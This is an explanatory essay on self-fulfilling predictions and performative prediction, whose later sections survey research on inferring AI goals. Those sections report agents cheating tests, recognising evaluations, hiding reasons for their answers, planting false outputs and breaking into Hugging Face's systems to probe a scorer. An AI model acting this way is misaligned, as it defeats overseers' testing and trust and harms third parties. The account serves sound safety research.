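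Let P be the forecast that Ana enters and f(P) the colour that the box shows in response. For Ana to be right, she needs

P = f(P)

This has no solution, because f turns green into red and red into green. Ben's private forecast Q only has to satisfy

Q = f(P)

which always has a solution. Ben is as much a part of the universe as Ana, but nothing connects his slip of paper to the box. An observer therefore doesn't have to be outside the universe to predict the box, and only has to keep the prediction from affecting it.

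Ismael argues that determinism doesn't make Laplace's intelligence possible, because nobody inside the universe could learn everything needed to determine the future. To be certain what will happen here in one second, an observer would have to know what is happening now up to 300,000 kilometres away, and no signal from that distance could arrive in time. She also argues that a prediction is itself one of the causes in the world, so it can interfere with the event it predicts.

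The interference explains more about ordinary forecasts than the missing information does. Ben can predict the box from its wiring and Ana's entry, without information from distant places. Dorst similarly argues, against philosophers who blame the limits of measurement, that someone could build a box that isn't sensitive to small errors, so even a predictor with imprecise information would know enough. His own solution is that the laws of nature only summarise everything that ever happens, including the future, so a predictor who will meet such a box can't already know them. This is relevant to Laplace's intelligence but makes no difference to Ana, who can't announce a correct forecast however much she knows about the laws.

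Dorst also mentions Gijsbers (2021), who argues that a proof by Alan Turing is relevant to the solution. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to work out, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would stop, and then did the opposite. Since computer programs can follow fixed rules and still defeat a predictor, it is less surprising that an agent can too.

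But the box's behaviour is easy to calculate, because it has only two possible inputs and a simple response to each. Ismael criticises Seth Lloyd on similar grounds. Lloyd used the halting problem to explain why people generally have to deliberate to find out what they will decide. Ismael replies that a quicker method wouldn't help, because people could use its result as a reason to decide otherwise.

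### When the announcement comes true

Ismael notes that a forecaster can usually ignore interference when predicting the tides or the Oscars, but not when predicting how people will react to an election forecast. Suppose that people are more willing to vote when they expect others to, and that publishing a turnout forecast p produces a turnout of

f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

| Published forecast | Actual turnout |
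|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.525 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 |

Only a forecast of 0.60 is accurate. The forecaster can find it by solving p = 0.3 + 0.5p. Mathematicians call this value a fixed point of f because f leaves it unchanged.

Oldenquist presents an argument about predicting one's own decisions from their causes. To be sure of a prediction, a person would have to check that making it won't change the decision. The result of that check is new knowledge that might also change the decision, so it needs its own check, and so on for ever. The turnout forecaster also faces an endless series of corrections, since each one changes the turnout again, but each correction is half the size of the last, and 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.075 + … adds up to 0.6. A forecaster who knows how people react to every possible forecast can solve the equation once instead of making each correction.

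In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that under quite general conditions there is a public forecast that stays correct after people react to it. If the forecast is a single number between 0 and 1, such as the proportion of people who will turn out, it is enough that turnout changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. Turnout can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so somewhere from 0 to 1 it must equal the forecast.

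There may be no fixed point if the agent's response to a prediction jumps. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, a machine predicts people's actions with 99 per cent accuracy as long as they don't see its predictions. Bob is a rebel. If he sees a prediction that he will do something with a probability of at least 50 per cent, he doesn't do it, and if he sees a lower probability, he does. No probability shown to Bob can be right, because his behaviour switches from one extreme to the other at 50 per cent.

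A crowd of rebels can be easier to forecast than a single rebel. Suppose that each voter stays at home if the published turnout forecast reaches a personal limit, and that these limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecast is p, the share who vote is 1 − p. A forecast of 0.5 will therefore come true, even though every voter reacts as abruptly as Bob.

An announced forecast may be true and still be useless. Suppose Ana can enter any probability q of green, and the box then shows green with probability 1 − q. Her forecast is right only if q = 1 − q, so q must be 0.5, which gives no information about which of the two colours will appear. Ben again does better by keeping his prediction private. If Ana enters 0.9, the box shows green with probability 0.1, so he can predict red and be right nine times out of ten.

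### Choosing which forecast to make true

Some reactions to a forecast have more than one fixed point. Suppose that when newspapers forecast that a share p of a bank's customers will withdraw their savings, the share who do so is 3p² − 2p³. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 would all come true. If the newspapers publish 0.4, about 35 per cent of customers withdraw their money, and if they publish 0.6, about 65 per cent do. If they keep updating the forecast to match the latest behaviour, a forecast that starts at 0.4 falls towards 0 and one that starts at 0.6 rises towards 1. Since forecasts of 0 and 1 would be equally accurate, a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that avoids a bank run.

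Ismael thinks people are in a similar position when they ask themselves what they will decide. She compares them to an oracle that displays answers on a screen and is asked what answer it is about to display. Any answer it displays will be correct, so it can choose the one whose effects it prefers. In the same way, people who answer the question by deciding can't be wrong about what they will decide, so they are free to choose the decision that leads to the future they want. She treats a decision as a kind of self-fulfilling prediction, and uses this to explain Anscombe's contrast between being sick and going for a walk. She adds that a decision doesn't guarantee the action, since someone who decides to get up early may stay in bed.

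Hieronymi wouldn't call a decision a prediction, because people don't base it on evidence. But Ismael also thinks that evidence doesn't constrain the choice, so their disagreement is partly about the word "prediction". If an agent always does what it is told it will do, an observer can choose any available action, announce it as a prediction and be right. The observer is then giving an instruction, and has a power that normally belongs to the person deciding.

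### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers study the same feedback in programs that learn from data. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues named it performative prediction in a 2020 paper. For example, if a bank's program predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. This can happen even if the applicant never sees the prediction, because the bank acts on it.

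Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two possible aims for the designers of such a program. A *performatively stable* program makes the best predictions for the behaviour that results from its use, so retraining it on the new data doesn't change it. A *performatively optimal* program has the lowest error once its effects on behaviour are included. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable program if the measure of error is mathematically well behaved and people don't react too strongly. In the turnout example, each new forecast halves the distance to 0.6. With the box that shows green with probability 1 − q, repeated retraining would make the forecast alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 indefinitely.

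The stable forecast doesn't always have the lowest error. Suppose the forecaster publishes the same probability of voting, p, for every citizen. The error for each citizen is (p − 1)² if they vote and p² if they don't.

| Published probability | Actual turnout | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The true forecast of 0.60 gets the worst score of the three. The forecast of 1.00 is false, because a fifth of citizens still stay at home, but publishing it persuades more people to vote. Citizens then behave more alike, so each one is easier to predict. A forecaster paid according to this score would do best by publicly forecasting 100 per cent turnout.

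## Inferring the goals of language models and AI agents

To infer an AI system's goals, an observer can restart it from the same point a hundred times and count how often it makes each choice, which is impossible with a person. The observer can also change one word of its instructions or read its internal activations as it runs. But an AI system may have learned from its training what tests look like, and may behave differently when it recognises one.

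### The same behaviour, different goals

Reinforcement learning can produce a program that pursues something other than what its designers meant to reward. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. The player usually starts at the left, with the coin at the far right. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues recount in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) that when researchers moved the coin, an agent trained on the usual levels ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent trained with coins in many different places did go for the coin.

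In the original levels, an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the right-hand wall make the same moves, so watching the agent there could not have revealed which goal it had. The coffee and company example has the same ambiguity, but here researchers could move the coin to distinguish the two goals.

More recent cases involve agents that write software or look for security flaws. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. Anthropic has reported agents that escaped from their test environments to cheat on tasks. Such cheating may be goal misgeneralisation, but if training sometimes rewarded cheats that nobody noticed, the agent learned to do what was rewarded. The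 behaviour looks the same either way, so an observer would also need to examine the training to tell which happened.

### Agents that recognise a test

Language models can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of tests and real use. Given one example of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. More capable models will probably be at least as good at this.

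Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers an observer who has only test results and must choose between two hypotheses about an agent. One is that the agent is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its designers intend in every situation, and the other is that it does so only in tests. If each action in each test has the same probability under both hypotheses, so does any record of the tests. By Bayes' rule, an observer who starts with odds of nine to one in favour of the aligned agent will still have those odds after a million passed tests.

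The theorem has three stated assumptions, and dropping any of them gives the observer something back.

| Assumption | What the observer gains without it |
|---|---|
| The observer sees the agent in only a limited set of test situations | Tests that covered real use too would expose any difference that mattered there |
| The agent can respond to cues that distinguish tests from real use | An agent that couldn't tell them apart couldn't save its bad behaviour for real use |
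| Two possible agents act alike in every test but differently elsewhere | An observer who could rule out one of them, for instance from knowledge of its training, could identify the other |

The proof depends mostly on its third assumption, that there are two agents no test can separate, which is almost the same as its conclusion. The proof would also apply to an agent that doesn't know it is being tested and simply fails on untested inputs.

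The gap between an agent's behaviour in tests and in real use is harder to close if the agent can recognise tests. If an ordinary fault affects one real input in a thousand, an observer who tests 3,000 inputs drawn at random from real use has a 95 per cent chance of finding it. But an agent that recognises the tests can pass them all, however many the observer runs, and still behave differently in real use.

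Making tests more realistic therefore helps, and Santos-Grueiro gives a bound on how much:

V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R))

V is the largest possible difference between how likely the agent is to do something in tests and in real use. R is whether the agent is in a test or in real use, Z is everything it can observe, and I is the information Z carries about R, measured with natural logarithms. Suppose tests and real use are equally common. If the agent's cues let it tell them apart 90 per cent of the time, V could be as high as 0.86. At 60 per cent the limit is 0.20, and at 51 per cent it is 0.02. These limits apply to average behaviour, so an agent could still misbehave on the rare occasions when it can be certain that it isn't in a test.

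Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails surround a bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in later use. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time in tests and 0.024 per cent in later use, while the second failed 0.008 per cent of the time in tests and 48.4 per cent in later use. An observer could have detected the second agent's shortcut by removing some guardrails from the tests, but would first have had to guess that guardrails were the cue.

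Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print one label when told it was being tested and another when told it was in real use. It chose correctly every time on new questions. When he reworded the announcements, it printed the right label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases, and about two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. The model had learned to respond to particular wording and had no general concept of a test. The experiment shows that a model can be trained to behave this way, which is all he claims. It does not measure how often ordinary training produces such a model.

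The theorem also assumes that behaviour is the only evidence. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2025) used a model's internal activity as well. The researchers trained a model to add a certain kind of note to its computer code only during tests. They then found and suppressed a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test-like prompts from others. The model began to write code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a cue that it was in a test. The case was favourable because the researchers knew what the hidden behaviour was and could check that they had brought it out. An observer who suppresses the same pattern in an unfamiliar model and sees no change can't be sure whether the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, or still recognises the test in some other way.

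### Recovering what training rewarded

If the agent behaves naturally, an observer can try inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on it. Language models make good test subjects because researchers can train one with a known reward, then check whether IRL recovers it. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) did this with four small models they trained to write less toxic text. The reward came from an existing program that classifies text as toxic or harmless.

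For each model, they collected 20,000 pairs of texts. Each pair continued the same prompt, one text coming from the model before this training and the other from the model after it. They then looked for a scoring rule that gives the later text the higher score. In the maximum-entropy version, the rule treats the later text as the better one with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/τ))

where Δ is its score minus the earlier text's score, and τ sets how decisive the rule is. Many scoring rules fit such pairs, for the reasons given in the section on past choices. Patel and colleagues try to narrow them down by concentrating on failures, the pairs that the current rule gets wrong or nearly ties. They add a correction to the score and train it on those pairs alone, under stricter requirements. One version also uses labels showing which texts are toxic, which an outside observer might not have.

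The table gives results for the largest model (410 million parameters). F1 measures how well the rule sorts toxic texts from harmless ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The last column shows how far the recovered scores are from the true rewards, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 2 (exact opposites).

| Maximum-entropy method | F1 | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
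| Failure-aware, with toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

On a separate set of 10,000 online comments, the version without labels was right 82.5 per cent of the time and standard IRL 77.0 per cent. Patel and colleagues write that this version also recovered the true reward most faithfully, but by their own figures it was further from the true reward than standard IRL. It could still classify more accurately, because a rule can put nearly every toxic text below the threshold and misjudge how much worse one is than another. A good classifier may therefore be a poor guide to what a model will do when it has to weigh a little toxicity against something else.

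The recovered reward was still useful. A new model trained with a failure-aware reward produced toxic outputs about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for a standard IRL reward and 4 per cent for the original reward.

Patel and colleagues prove that the stricter requirements shrink the set of rewards that fit. As with the feasible sets described earlier, a smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward. The later model will sometimes, by chance, write the more toxic text of a pair. The true reward would then score the later model's text lower, and the method would treat that pair as a failure and give it extra weight.

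The researchers also knew they were looking for toxicity, so they chose prompts likely to provoke toxic text and measured how toxic the output was. They accept that the result may miss the model's broader preferences. A contributor to *From personas to intentions* proposes a more open-ended search called inverse constitution learning. The observer would try to reconstruct the written principles that a model seems to follow, using its behaviour, its explanations and traces of its internal workings.

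### Testing whether the agent intended an outcome

A narrower question is whether an agent did something *in order to* bring about a particular result. Ward and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the result were certain anyway. If the agent would then have no reason to prefer its action to some alternative, it intended the result. More precisely, let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, and U the total utility the agent receives, which plays the same role as reward. The agent intended the outcome if

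E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with the outcome guaranteed]

and if guaranteeing any smaller set of outcomes, or guaranteeing them in fewer circumstances, would not be enough.

One example is a program that recommends videos and receives a reward of 1 whenever a user watches. Half its users like comedy and half like drama, and they watch only if the program shows them their favourite kind or something addictive. The program shows everyone addictive videos, so it always receives 1. The alternative of showing all users the kind they don't like would earn 0. If users were certain to watch whatever appeared, the alternative would also earn 1, and the program would have no reason to choose addictive videos. It therefore intended to make people watch. If the addictive videos also keep people up late, the same test shows that the program did not intend the lost sleep, because the alternative would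 still earn 0 even if people were certain to stay up late anyway.

An observer usually doesn't know an agent's utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that needs only behaviour. The observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the original CoinRun agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough to explain why it ran there.

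They also tried the test on GPT-4. When someone who feared they were having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the question included the words "An ambulance is already on the way", GPT-4 recommended aspirin. By the behavioural test, this change implies that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the person medical help.

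In the next example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised their purpose from the start, and the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful.

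With language models, an observer usually guarantees an outcome by changing the prompt, but the new words may also affect the model's behaviour in other ways. As a control, the observer could mention C-4 without claiming that the user already knows how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the mention of C-4 would explain the refusal.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test agrees with the original definition if the agent always responds optimally to changes and switches its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. This assumption rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agents. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is also doubtful for language models.

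### Where an answer becomes settled

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, usually choosing each at random according to a set of probabilities. An observer can therefore cut a finished response at any point, have the model complete it many times, and count how often each final answer comes up. Suppose 40 per cent of continuations reach the original answer when the response is cut just before a sentence, and 95 per cent do when it is cut just after. That sentence then largely settled the answer, and is the closest thing to a decision point that an observer can measure in the text.

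In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow and colleagues (2024) applied this method to single tokens. They found "forking tokens", where choosing a different token would have led to a very different answer. Surprisingly, some were punctuation marks.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied the reasoning that models write out before they answer, sampling 100 continuations at each sentence. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first is a zero that drops out, so the answer is 19. The model was heading for 20 until it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal, which led most continuations to 19. Across problems, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step tended to affect the answer more than those that carried out calculations.

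An observer working on a finished text doesn't have to trade false alarms against late detection, as a live detector does, but is still limited by sampling error. With 100 continuations, a measured share of 50 per cent could easily reflect a true share of 40 or 60, so small shifts don't show up. At a true fork, a random draw may settle the answer, as it does when a shopper picks one of ten identical tins, in which case the observer can find the decision point without finding a reason for the decision.

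A model's internal activity sometimes reveals a choice before its text does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They found activity representing the word "rabbit" before the model began the second line, which would end in that word. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

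In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues (2026) trained small programs called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still writing out its reasoning. On easy general-knowledge questions, the probes could identify the answer long before a reader of the text could. On difficult science questions, the answer emerged more gradually. Stopping the model once a probe's prediction reached high confidence shortened the text by up to 80 per cent on the easy questions and 30 per cent on the difficult ones, with similar accuracy.

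An early signal of a model's choice, like one in a brain, may reflect only a leaning, but in a model the observer can check by sampling many continuations from that point. If nearly all of them give the same answer, the choice is settled for practical purposes. Suppressing the activity that carries the signal shows whether it helps to produce the choice.

### What written reasoning shows

An observer could also read a model's written reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39 per cent.

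The presence of a motive in the reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose agents with a certain motive write about it 25 per cent of the time, and agents without it do so 1 per cent of the time. Finding it multiplies the odds that the agent has the motive by 25, while not finding it multiplies them by about 0.76, which is a small change.

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer, because the model reads its earlier text as it writes the rest. The *Thought Anchors* experiments show that changing a sentence in the reasoning can change the answer. But a sentence can influence an answer without giving the real reason for it, and the experiments with hints show that the real reason can be missing from the text.

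### Predicting motives from training

An observer can infer an agent's motives from its training rather than its behaviour, by asking which motives the training would have favoured. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) develops this approach, treating training as a selection process acting on whatever inside a model influences its actions. A motive gains influence when it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. Motives to do what users ask, to get a high score, or to do well in training for the sake of power later can all gain influence this way.

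As a toy example, suppose a motive to do what the user asks starts with 99 per cent of the influence over an agent's actions, and a motive to score highly starts with 1 per cent. If both motives always lead to the same behaviour, training never changes their shares. But if tricks sometimes fool the scorer, and each round of training cuts the first motive's influence relative to the second by 5 per cent, the motive to score highly has 63 per cent of the influence after 100 rounds.

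This can tell an observer what to look for before the agent has done anything wrong, but it helps least in the cases where behaviour is also least informative. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment if the motives behind it differ. When several motives earn the same reward, the prediction depends on how much influence each had to begin with, which nobody knows how to measure. The post adds that the model leaves out the effect of an AI system's own reflection on what it wants.

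### Models' predictions of themselves

A model might also have information about itself that an observer can't see. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) tested this by asking models to predict features of the answers they would give to various prompts, such as the second character of an answer. After training on records of its own behaviour, Llama 3 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8 per cent of the time after training on the same records. Llama seems to have used information that wasn't in the records. But the advantage held only for simple tasks, and the models did poorly at predicting features of longer texts.

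Later results are mixed. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to make risky choices without telling them what the choices had in common, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked 21 models about grammar and likely next words. A model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model.

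Santos-Grueiro's theorem also applies to a model's predictions about its own behaviour, because those predictions are also behaviour. An agent that behaves well only in tests can also predict, during a test, that it will always behave well.

### Inferring a motive from the record

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked, although the obvious explanation was that they wanted to steal the answers.

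The order of events is good evidence for this. To complete a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had broken into its target. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of starting to share information, more than two days before the attack began. This is close to a natural version of Ward and colleagues' test. The agents carried on when they could already generate the flags, so getting them can't have been the whole reason for the attack.

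The investigators also had to know what the agents believed, because the agents, like the walker who sets out for a closed café, were acting on a false belief. The agents thought the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained in an unintended way, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. An observer who assumed the agents knew there was no check would have seen no reason for them to study the scorer, and might have gone back to the theory that they were stealing answers.

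The remaining evidence came from over 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their written reasoning. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn about the scorer so they could trick or tamper with it. Others were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for shared equipment and passwords. Ajeya Cotra, also an investigator, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that even she was surprised by how obsessively the agents thought about the scorer.

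At least 96 of the records contained false outputs that agents had planted while learning to disguise their actions, though the ones METR found were small, obvious trials. The agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. Their reasoning is therefore more believable, although it may still leave things out.

The three people had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI systems, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse it. Greenblatt estimated that this model had accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. A reader comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* quotes a METR footnote about an analysis that failed to make clear that one agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific evidence that the model doing the analysis had understated this on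 purpose.

The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use. They therefore lost a major advantage of studying an AI system, which is being able to run it again. With access to the model, they could have told new copies that the scorer checked only the flag, and seen whether any still attacked Hugging Face.
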